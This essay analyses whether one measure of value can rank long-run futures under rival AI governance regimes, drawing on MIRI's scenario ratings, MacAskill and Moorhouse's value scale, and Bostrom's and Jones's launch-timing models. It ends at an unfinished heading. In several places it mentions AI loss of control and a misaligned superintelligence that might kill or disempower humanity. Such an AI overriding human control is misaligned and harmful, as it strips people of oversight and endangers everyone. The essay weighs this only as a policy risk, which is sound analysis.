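# Can One Measure Compare Long-Run Welfare Under Different Ways of Governing AI?

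## What is being compared, and what must a common measure do?

A governance regime for advanced AI is a lasting set of rules and powers that determines who may build and use the most capable systems, how fast, and under whose control. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about which regime to adopt, and many of them argue from long-run outcomes, such as whether humanity survives, keeps control of its affairs or cures its diseases. Anyone who argues this way is comparing whole futures, which may differ in who lives in them, what kinds of minds they contain and how long they last. A common measure would rank the futures of every regime on a single scale. Whether such a scale exists is largely a question for ethics, economics and decision theory.

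In the autumn of 2026, the United States was still choosing how to govern AI. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By 3 December, the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation to slow frontier development, though he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a pause until a new federal department has written safety rules, and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people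 across most fields or could disempower them. Their bills were still in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January.

### Four regimes

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, describes a wider set of options. Under Off Switch and Halt, countries jointly build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and at some point use them to impose a worldwide moratorium. The moratorium would end once the field had justified confidence that work could safely resume, which might take decades of research. Under a US National Project, the American government races to develop advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. Light-Touch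 is close to the present arrangement, with private companies in the lead and little government intervention. Under Threat of Sabotage, progress stays slow because countries threaten to wreck one another's projects.

The team rated each scenario on four risks. "Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship, become very hard to change for a very long time.

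| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The team, speaking for itself and not for MIRI as a whole, favours Off Switch and Halt and thinks every other scenario carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. If one accepts the ratings, that preference doesn't require weighing one risk against another, because the halt does at least as well as each rival in every column and better in two or more. But the National Project has a lower risk of misuse than Light-Touch and higher risks of war and lock-in. To rank those two, one has to say how much extra risk of war a given reduction in misuse is worth, which can't be worked out from ratings of low, mid and high.

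The table also has no column for benefits. The team lists "slow AI benefits" among the drawbacks of a halt, but the risk ratings don't include benefits. Someone who expects the benefits to be enormous could agree with all sixteen ratings and still prefer a different regime.

The names of regimes can also be misleading. The team has seen no credible account of how Light-Touch could stay stable, since it expects governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance. Judging Light-Touch over the long run therefore mostly means judging whatever replaces it. "Slowing down" is at least as vague. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes one of Amodei's proposals as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI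 Apocalypse*, wants a pause of perhaps ten years in training frontier models. He and his co-authors would enforce it by replacing today's AI chips with chips that can run models but are of little practical use for training them. There is no reason to expect these two delays to have similar effects on the far future.

### Futures, prospects and baselines

Call one complete way the world could go from now on a *future*. No regime picks out a single future, because too much else is undecided. The Centre for Future Generations, in *The future of AI*, makes this vivid with five scenarios that each have two endings. In the one called Plateau, AI progress stalls, and in 2027 a fictional company stakes everything on one huge training run. In one ending the run disappoints, investors flee, and cheap, modest AI spreads through a fairly calm world. In the other it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable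 model for anyone to download, and a group of outsiders breaks its safeguards and sets off a wave of automated hacking. The same rules were in force up to the fork. (Both endings stop in 2029, when the long run has barely started.)

A regime gives a *prospect*, which is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. Choosing a regime means choosing a prospect, so a good choice can still lead to a bad future.

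A claim that a regime makes things better is also a counterfactual comparison between what happens under that regime and what would have happened under some alternative, the *baseline*. Nobody can observe both, so at least one side of the comparison must be inferred. Much of the argument over a pause involves different baselines and different pauses. Amodei's objection that authoritarian states must not build AI first has most force against a pause that binds some countries and leaves others free, while MIRI's team has in mind a halt that binds everyone. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recognized this difference. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

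When two regimes are measured against the same baseline, the baseline cancels out of the comparison between them. If the regimes have values X and Y and the baseline has value B, then (X − B) − (Y − B) is just X − Y. Different baselines don't cancel this way. For example, a supporter of a halt may measure it against extinction, while a critic measures it against a world of cured diseases. Both may have the arithmetic right, but they have compared the halt with different things.

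### Welfare and scales

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. Income and health are evidence of a person's welfare, but they are not the same thing. To get from individual welfare to the value of a whole future, one must also decide whose welfare counts and how to combine it. Things other than welfare might matter too. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI declares that it would rather never build superintelligence than let people lose control of their future by building it. OpenAI may mean that people who lose control will sooner or later fare badly, which is a claim about welfare. Or it may mean that control matters in itself, so that a future of comfortable but powerless people ranks below a poorer one in which people govern themselves. A measure based on welfare alone can represent only the first view.

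OpenAI's preference is *ordinal*, meaning that it ranks one outcome above another without indicating how far above. Finishing positions in a race are also ordinal, since the winner may have won by a second or by an hour. Changing the labels on an ordinal scale loses no information as long as the order stays the same.

On a *cardinal* scale, the sizes of differences also have meaning. With calendar years, for example, the gap between 1900 and 1950 is half the gap between 1900 and 2000, but it makes no sense to call the year 2000 twice the year 1000, because the starting point is a convention. Replacing every value v on such a scale with av + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, loses no information. A *ratio* scale, such as a person's age, also has a true zero, so the only change that loses no information is multiplying every value by a positive number. Anyone who calls one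 future ten times as good as another has assumed a ratio scale of value. Assigning 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, meaning one near the top of how well things could go, fixes two points by convention and leaves open whether extinction is a true zero.

### The four parts of a common measure

A common measure must supply a description of the possible futures, a ranking of their value, a probability for each future under each regime, and a rule for combining value and probability into a verdict. Public arguments rarely supply all four. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes two supporters of the bill who work at AI companies. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". A comparison also requires the probability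 of catastrophe under a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". He describes two futures, ranks them, and has a rule for such gambles, but gives no probabilities. Someone more willing to take risks might accept his description and still choose to gamble.

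The standard rule in economics and decision theory is to choose the regime with the largest expected value, which is the sum of each future's value multiplied by its probability. If a regime gives futures 1 to n the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and those futures have values v₁ to vₙ, its expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ. The rule requires a cardinal scale, because different numbers can represent the same ranking of futures and give different averages.

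MIRI's team instead wants to avoid strategies that impose a substantial risk of catastrophic harm. This is in effect a threshold, which sorts regimes into acceptable and unacceptable but doesn't rank two acceptable regimes against each other. With expected value, if the necessary numbers are available, either one of any two prospects is better or they are equally good, a condition that philosophers call *completeness*.

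### Two invented regimes

An invented case shows how much hangs on each part. Suppose that there are two regimes on offer. The *slow* regime is an international agreement that delays the development of advanced AI. The *fast* regime is competition between companies under national rules. Suppose too that only four futures are possible, with these probabilities:

| Future | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
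| Extinction | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A civilisation like today's | 0.40 | 0 |
| An abundant society confined to the solar system | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A near-best future | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The numbers are assumed rather than forecast. In this example, delay makes extinction less likely, but it may also become permanent and leave the world roughly as it is. Competition either transforms civilisation or ends it. Each row stands for a vast number of complete futures, which the case treats as one. That simplification has a drawback, because a near-best future reached slowly would almost certainly contain different people from one reached fast.

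Suppose for now that the table lists the futures from worst to best. That order would be enough to choose a regime if one regime gave at least as good a chance of reaching every level and a better chance of reaching some. Slow gives a 0.90 chance of a future at least as good as today's civilisation, and fast gives 0.70. But fast gives a higher chance of a future at least as good as the abundant society (0.70 against 0.50) and of the near-best future (0.20 against 0.10). Neither regime does at least as well at every level, so the order alone does not settle the choice.

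A cardinal scale would settle it, given expected value as the rule. Let a be the gap in value between extinction and a civilisation like today's, b the gap from there to the abundant society, and c the gap from the abundant society to the near-best future. Slow has a 0.20 better chance of securing gap a, fast has a 0.20 better chance of securing gap b, and fast has a 0.10 better chance of securing gap c. The expected value of slow minus that of fast is therefore

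0.20a − 0.20b − 0.10c,

which is positive exactly when a is greater than b + c/2. So slow is the better regime if the step from extinction to something like the present is worth more than the step from the present to abundance plus half of the step from abundance to the near-best. People who agree on every probability in the table can easily disagree about that. The zero point plays no role, because the formula contains only differences.

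A different rule can make the gaps irrelevant. Someone who cares only about minimizing the chance of the worst future will choose slow whatever a, b and c are, and someone who cares only about maximizing the chance of the best future will choose fast. Few people would defend either of these extreme rules without qualification, but milder caution also moves the choice toward slow.

### Three ways a comparison can fail

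Someone who tries to fill in a, b and c may get stuck because there is no fact to find. The abundant society might offer long and pleasant lives to minds quite unlike human ones, while a civilisation like today's offers shorter and harder lives of a familiar kind. Perhaps neither is better and they are not equally good. The two would then be incomparable, and completeness would fail. More evidence about what the futures would be like would not help, because the ranking itself has a gap.

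Or there may be a fact that nobody can know. An international delay either would or would not cut the risk of extinction by roughly the amount in the table, but nobody can observe the world both with and without the delay. In that case the measure can be sound in principle even though its inputs are unknown. Research may narrow the range, but it is unclear how far it can do so for consequences centuries away.

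People may also disagree. Disagreement is the easiest of these failures to observe and the hardest to interpret, because there may be no fact to find, the fact may be hard to know, or one side may have made a mistake. It helps to ask what would end the dispute. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop", so a good part of his disagreement with those who want a ban is about probabilities, and evidence could in principle change his mind. But people who had all the available evidence could still disagree about whether comfortable but powerless people have lost something that no amount of welfare makes up for. The two sides might still agree on a regime, by a vote or a bargain, without agreeing on which future is better.

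## Can one scale run from extinction to the best possible future?

Filling in gaps a, b and c in the invented case requires a unit of value. The most explicit proposal for one is in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse. The series gives extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1, and it values every other future by comparing it with a gamble between those two.

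We can measure the value of the abundant society confined to the solar system by comparing having it for certain with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The gamble is presumably better when p is close to 1 and worse when p is close to 0. The society's value is the p at which the two options are equally good. If that p is 0.2, the society lies a fifth of the way from extinction to the best feasible future.

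For the upper end of the scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged by someone much better informed than anyone alive. They keep this benchmark the same for every regime. If it changed with the regime, one that improved every possible outcome would also raise the benchmark and might seem to have achieved nothing.

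Some futures could score above 1, and futures worse than extinction score below 0. We can score a future worse than extinction by finding the gamble between it and the best feasible future that is exactly as good as extinction. If the best future has probability q in that gamble, the bad future scores −q/(1 − q). MacAskill and Moorhouse use the example of a view on which the worst feasible future scores −10,000. Someone who holds this view would prefer certain extinction to a gamble between the best and worst feasible futures unless the chance of the worst were below about one in 10,000.

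Extinction is an imprecise zero point. MacAskill and finm (2025) summarised the proposal in a forum post, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (finm is Moorhouse's username). A reader objected that humanity could die out violently tomorrow or dwindle pleasantly over a million years, and that these can't both be worth 0. The reply conceded that the essay should at least have specified near-term extinction, and that an exact zero would need a very specific description.

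### Four axioms

The method works only if comparisons between prospects satisfy four conditions. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out these conditions for an individual's preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply them to judgments about which prospects are better, regardless of who prefers them.

Completeness means that any two prospects can be ranked, so the abundant society can be ranked against every gamble. Without it, the society might be incomparable with a range of gambles, say those with p between 0.1 and 0.4, and would then have no single value.

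Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It rules out cycles, which no single scale can represent.

Continuity is the assumption that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, which guarantees a break-even point. Someone rejects continuity if they think the best feasible future is better than a civilisation like today's but would not accept any chance of extinction, however small, to reach it. No break-even probability p of the best future below 1 can represent that judgement.

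Under Independence, if A is better than B, then replacing B with A in a larger gamble, and leaving the rest alone, makes the larger gamble better. If A and B are equally good, the replacement makes no difference. So if an abundant society is worth 0.2, replacing it anywhere in a regime's prospect with a 20% chance of the best feasible future and an 80% chance of extinction leaves the prospect equally good. Replacing the outcome in every row of the table this way leaves only two possible outcomes, and the regime's score is the total probability of the better one. A score of 0.28 means that the regime is as good as a 28% chance of the best feasible future and a 72% chance of extinction.

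This also means that the values already include caution about risk before anyone averages them. Someone who hates gambling with extinction will demand a high p before giving up a decent future, and will therefore value decent futures highly.

### Surviving and flourishing

With the scale in hand, MacAskill and Philip Trammell split the expected value of the future, EV, into two factors. They start from an identity:

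EV = P(survival) × EV(given survival) + P(no survival) × EV(given no survival),

where survival means getting through this century without anything that locks in a future worth about 0. The second term is then about 0 by definition. From the first they drop the futures in which civilisation gets through this century and dies out later, on the ground that almost all expected value lies in the very distant future. That leaves three factors: the chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving later centuries as well, and the expected value of a future that survives both. They assume that nothing done now affects the middle one. A factor that is the same for every option can't change their ranking, so they divide it out and get, approximately,

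EV = S × F.

S, or Surviving, is the probability of survival this century. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if civilisation survives.

MacAskill's example has S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, figures he describes as close to his own views, so EV is 0.08. Removing all risk to survival raises S to 1 and EV to 0.10, a gain of 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as feasible if we survive raises F to 1 and EV to 0.80, a gain of 72% of that value, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to just 0.125 would add as much value as removing all risk to survival.

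The ratio depends heavily on F. MacAskill put F below 1% in an earlier book, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, but he has since changed his mind. With S still at 0.8, an F of 0.01 would make the ratio 396. The ratio also measures only how much there is to gain. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times harder to improve than Surviving, but they think its greater neglect roughly offsets this. The calculation also treats a world that narrowly escapes catastrophe as no worse run than any other.

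Two of the assumptions seem less plausible when the options are governance regimes. A permanent moratorium could reduce the risk of extinction in later centuries as well as in this one. If so, the factor that MacAskill and Trammell divided out would differ between regimes. They think relaxing the assumption would strengthen their argument, but they were comparing kinds of charitable work, not governance regimes.

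The other problem is how survival is defined. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as near 0 if its value is within 0.001 of 0. Elsewhere in the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, all wonderfully happy and free, with peace, progress and a restored natural world. In an illustrative table, they give it a value of 0.0001 on one moral view. On that view, any event that locked in this utopia would count as a failure to survive. MacAskill and Trammell admit that their dividing line is sometimes unintuitive and that they couldn't find a better one.

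### Two valuations of slow and fast

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view *fussy* if only a narrow range of futures comes close in value to the best, and *easygoing* if a wide range does. The invented case shows how this distinction can affect the choice of regime. The probabilities below are the same as before, and the two columns of values are assumed.

| Future | Slow | Fast | Fussy value | Easygoing value |
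|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| A civilisation like today's | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| An abundant society confined to the solar system | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A near-best future | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the fussy view, slow scores (0.40 × 0.05) + (0.40 × 0.2) + (0.10 × 0.9) = 0.19 and fast scores (0.50 × 0.2) + (0.20 × 0.9) = 0.28, so fast is better. On the easygoing view, with the same probabilities, slow scores 0.24 + 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.70 and fast scores 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65, so the ranking reverses.

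Splitting the scores into S and F shows why. Slow has an S of 0.9 and fast has an S of 0.7. If civilisation survives, fast leads to the better future on both views: F is 0.40 against 0.21 on the fussy view, and 0.93 against 0.78 on the easygoing one. But slow is about 1.29 times as likely to lead to survival, so fast gets the higher overall score only if its F is more than 1.29 times slow's. Its F is 1.9 times slow's on the fussy view, but only 1.2 times on the easygoing one.

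These fussy values are milder than the ones MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind. If the middle two futures were worth almost nothing, slow would score 0.09 and fast 0.18. The comparison would then depend almost entirely on the chance of a near-best future, which is probably the hardest number in the table to estimate.

A future can score low and still be good. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says the framing has a "missing mood", since a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could contain far more joy and discovery than humanity has known so far. He also distinguishes the prospect with the highest expected value from the right choice. A government could accept the fussy scores and still reject the fast option because it thinks it wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

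### Are most moral views fussy?

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is counterintuitive. Most people would surely choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of a best-case future with extinction otherwise. They think this judgement is mistaken and give two kinds of argument against it.

A serious flaw could go unnoticed by nearly everyone living with it, as slavery often did. A happy and abundant society might own digital minds as if they were software, which would be a catastrophe if those minds matter morally. Or it might give them the vote, soon be governed by them, and lose whatever is distinctively valuable about human ways of living. Often no option is safe on every reasonable view. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest that the value of a future is more like a product of factors than a sum. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87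 average 0.78, but their product is about 0.02.

In the toy model, a future's value is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value is 1/2 raised to the power N. With five factors, the average is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, so the average future is worth about a fifteenth of an excellent one.

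Carl Shulman, commenting on the summary by MacAskill and finm, objected that the model undermines the case for improving the future. If value depends on a great many factors, most of them will still be wrong after any intervention, and the future's value will have risen from perhaps a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth. He argued that far more is at stake in worlds where good outcomes are robust but something might disrupt them. MacAskill replied that this holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, and that one could also improve many factors together.

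The number of factors, though, is partly a matter of description. Splitting one factor into two, each with the same uniform distribution, halves the expected value of the future, even though nothing about the future has changed. The assumption that the factors are independent matters just as much. Moorhouse points out that correlated factors raise the expected value even if no single factor improves on average. If five factors always took the same value, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times as high as if they were independent. The way a society governs itself could plausibly make many factors go well or badly together.

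*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a published reply, raises a different problem. A model that multiplies factors between 0 and 1 can't rate any future as worse than extinction, but a future that spreads suffering wildlife or mistreated digital minds across the universe might be worse. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number. Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think them very unlikely or safe to ignore. Leaving them out could change which regime ranks higher, since a regime that makes great futures more likely may also make terrible ones more likely.

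The second argument sorts moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with resources. On a *linear* view, twice the resources allow twice the value. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so on this view an ideal society filling only the Milky Way would achieve a 20-billionth of the possible value. If the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, a near-best future would also require putting nearly all those resources to nearly the best use. The evidence that the best uses are far better is thin. It includes Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take as hyperbole, and a survey in which over half of the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also argue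 that uncertainty about how much the uses differ in value is enough to make the expected difference large.

Linear views that add up value and are neutral about risk face a further difficulty. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for which the expected sum of value in humanity's future is undefined. Under ordinary expected value theory, no real option would then be better than any other, and S × F would be undefined.

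MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most *bounded* views, which put a ceiling on value, are still fussy. A ceiling might let a modest future come close to the best. But if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, the universe is so large that humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, even a curve that flattens toward a ceiling is almost straight, so the view is linear in practice.

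Suppose instead that the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough that a common-sense utopia around a single star would reach more than half of it. The result then depends on how goods and bads combine. If each has its own ceiling, and the two are symmetrical, one star system's worth of bad things subtracts more than half of the maximum. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars could contain that much bad if one part in 10²² of its resources produced bad things.

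Subtracting bads from goods before applying the ceiling does make the view easygoing. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by happiness elsewhere, would be worth the same as extinction, and adding one small utopia would make it mostly great. To prevent that jump, a commenter called OscarD proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, so that one more happy society barely changes the total. MacAskill agreed that this works and traced the idea to Yew-Kwang Ng, but objected that it makes the value of one region depend on what happens in others, and that it probably makes near-term extinction look good on average. OscarD accepted this and said he leans towards a linear view.

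The case for fussiness works by elimination, so it is only as strong as the comparison between the problems of the rival views. Linear views have serious problems too. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that harder to believe than the tipping problem has reason to stay easygoing. The number of fussy types of view doesn't show how much confidence they deserve, because it depends on how one sorts them. The question matters for setting priorities, because *Beyond Existential Risk* lists bounded value among the possible grounds for thinking that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, in which case concentrating on survival alone would be justified.

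### Judging the gambles

Each score is relative to one moral view. The 0.28 for fast on the fussy view and the 0.65 on the easygoing one are fractions of different things, because the views differ on which feasible future is best and how much better it is than extinction. Averaging the scores would treat the distance from 0 to 1 as equal across views, which MacAskill warns in the same forum discussion "would be a big mistake". The scale also requires any two prospects to be comparable within a single view. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "a very substantive assumption" and leave open how plausible it is.

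Even if every answer exists, people may be unable to give it. The common-sense utopia is again the clearest case. Most people's intuition puts its value above 0.1, but MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that intuition because they find the views that would support it implausible. They therefore derive the break-even probability from a theory of value instead of measuring value by asking people about the gamble.

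That may be unavoidable. Someone who gives the abundant society a value of 0.2 is claiming that it is exactly as good as a one-in-five chance of the best possible future. Judging that comparison directly would require some idea of what such a future would be like, and MacAskill himself advises people to act as if they knew next to nothing about it.

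## What have existing calculations compared, and what did they find?

Several researchers have calculated how much extinction risk advanced AI would be worth, using years of life and amounts of consumption, which are easier to judge than gambles on the best possible future. Their answers differ widely. In one calculation, launching superintelligence immediately is better than never launching it as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. In another, the limit is 0.28%.

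### Years of life for people alive now

The higher figure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He uses quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year of life by how good it is, and counts only the years of people alive now. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die anyway.

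If a person's chance of dying each year stays constant at m, their remaining life expectancy is 1/m years. Bostrom estimates that the average person today has 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

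Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after, and x the risk that the launch kills everyone. Never launching gives the average person q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years, and launching now gives (1 − x)q₁/m₁. Launching now is therefore better when

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

If quality of life stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Doubling the quality of life in that second case would raise the limit to 67%.

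The limit also depends on the baseline. If ordinary medicine were going to give people 1,400 years anyway, and superintelligence made life no better, no risk would be worth taking. The formula also can't represent futures worse than death, because both quality weights are positive and a failed launch counts as zero. Bostrom points out that it leaves out failures less bad than extinction too, since x is the risk of extinction and a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone.

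### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never. Bostrom next supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction g each year, so that an initial risk p₀ falls to p₀e^(−rt) after t years, where r = −ln(1 − g). Waiting makes the launch safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Expected remaining life-years are highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

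(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below that level, the best delay is zero. His formula gives these delays in years:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 5% | 0 | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and if it improves very slowly, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, the best launch date is almost nine years away, and even then the launch has a 32% chance of killing everyone.

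Discounting can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, and life after the launch is longer but no better, the best delay without discounting is 9.4 years. If each year of life counts for 3% less than the one before just because it comes later, the delay grows to 11.3 years, because discounting removes most of the value of the distant centuries that a launch might add, but much less of the value of the next few decades. But if life after a successful launch is ten times as good, the same discount rate cuts the delay from 9.1 years to 4.1, because waiting postpones that much better life.

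In the same example, with a 3% discount rate, even an unlimited improvement in quality of life would justify launching immediately only at risks below about 34%. At higher risks, waiting raises the chance of getting that better life by enough to outweigh the deaths during the delay and the discounting of later benefits.

Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns to life, so that ten extra years matter less to someone who already expects centuries. This lengthens the waits only somewhat, because the health economics estimates he uses imply mild diminishing returns. In a simple choice between 40 years for certain and a gamble on 1,400, those estimates lower the 97% limit only to about 93%. He rejects a much stronger version, in which a life is full at about seventy and further years add little. That version would make the best launch date significantly later.

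In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. This often makes it best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, it is better to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones than to fix the date in advance.

The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or badly off have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. A planner who gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually launch earlier than one who simply adds up life-years.

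### What the life-year total leaves out

If survivors would live for 1,400 years, a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone gives the average person 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Killing a randomly chosen 97% of people for certain, so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, would give the same average. Critics of Bostrom have objected that by any measure on which the launch is an improvement, the killing must be one too, and almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations has reason to think the launch is even worse than the killing, because the killing would leave survivors who could have descendants.

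Bostrom has replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. The simple model leaves out diminishing returns and how benefits are distributed, though his later models partly address these omissions. He adds that killing people might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the two have the same measured consequences. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves some people dead and others with 1,400 years of life, which matters to those who care about equality of outcomes.

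Appealing to diminishing returns doesn't answer the objection. In both cases each person faces a 97% chance of death and a 3% chance of a very long life, so any total of individual expected utilities is the same, however steeply returns diminish. Bostrom's other two replies distinguish the cases by adding something the total doesn't include.

Another complaint is that a total of life-years leaves out some of what people alive now want. Many of them want their children to flourish, humanity to continue, and the world to remain one they can understand, and a person-affecting view could count those wishes as part of their interests. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, guesses that if people were offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for some risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030, most would find even a 1% risk absurd. He cites no survey, so this is weak evidence of how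 much risk people would accept, but it is hard to believe that most would accept anything close to 97%.

Bostrom expects much of people's concern for others to cancel out, since the old care about the young and the young care about the old. That doesn't cover concern for people who don't exist yet. On that, he says he is analysing one perspective, which might form part of a more plausible view, and leaving the impersonal perspective for later work. He also writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the restriction "a kind of deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom should be held responsible for choosing to publish this half first. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Refining the life-year total wouldn't settle this objection,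 because consent is about who may decide.

Even a modest concern for later generations can greatly delay the best launch date. In the earlier case, the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year. People alive now do best if the launch comes after 8.8 years, which gives them an average of 774 more years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future people, the launch could wait until almost 22 years from now, and the risk would fall from 32% to about 16%. The average changes slowly around its peak, so a long delay takes relatively little from people alive now while greatly reducing the risk.

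### Growth against extinction

Economists more often measure the benefits of AI in consumption. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In Bostrom's description of the model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. The result depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

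Economists often describe the curvature of utility with a number, θ. When θ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Jones used logarithmic utility in the first of two models to make the trade-off clear, according to a lecture summary by Markus' Academy (2023). When θ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much utility as the one before, so even endless growth can add only a limited amount.

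A stripped-down version with assumed numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 8% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that growth and risk both end when the planner switches it off. The planner wants to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of the consumption reached. The best time to stop is when one more year of growth adds exactly as much as the risk takes away:

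u(c)/(u′(c)c) = 8%/1% = 8.

Here u(c) is the utility of consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Suppose this value is 5 today. It rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption is worth less to them while staying alive is worth at least as much as before. The planner stops when the value reaches 8.

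With θ equal to 1, the planner runs the AI for about 38 years, until people are 20 times as rich, and accepts a 31% chance of extinction along the way. With θ equal to 2, the planner stops after about five years, when people are one and a half times as rich, and accepts a 5% chance. The two planners assume the same growth rate, danger and value of life today, and differ only on how much good it does to make rich people richer.

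Bostrom reports that the tolerable risk in Jones's model becomes much larger if AI also reduces mortality. The planner is then risking years of life to gain more of them, and extra years needn't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does.

Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model so that growth can continue without AI and a pause can make AI safer. According to an August 2025 correction, the code used to find the best pauses had settled on local optima, which were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases. This mistake is easy to make when a short pause is worse than none but a longer one is better than either.

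### Tolerating 0.28%

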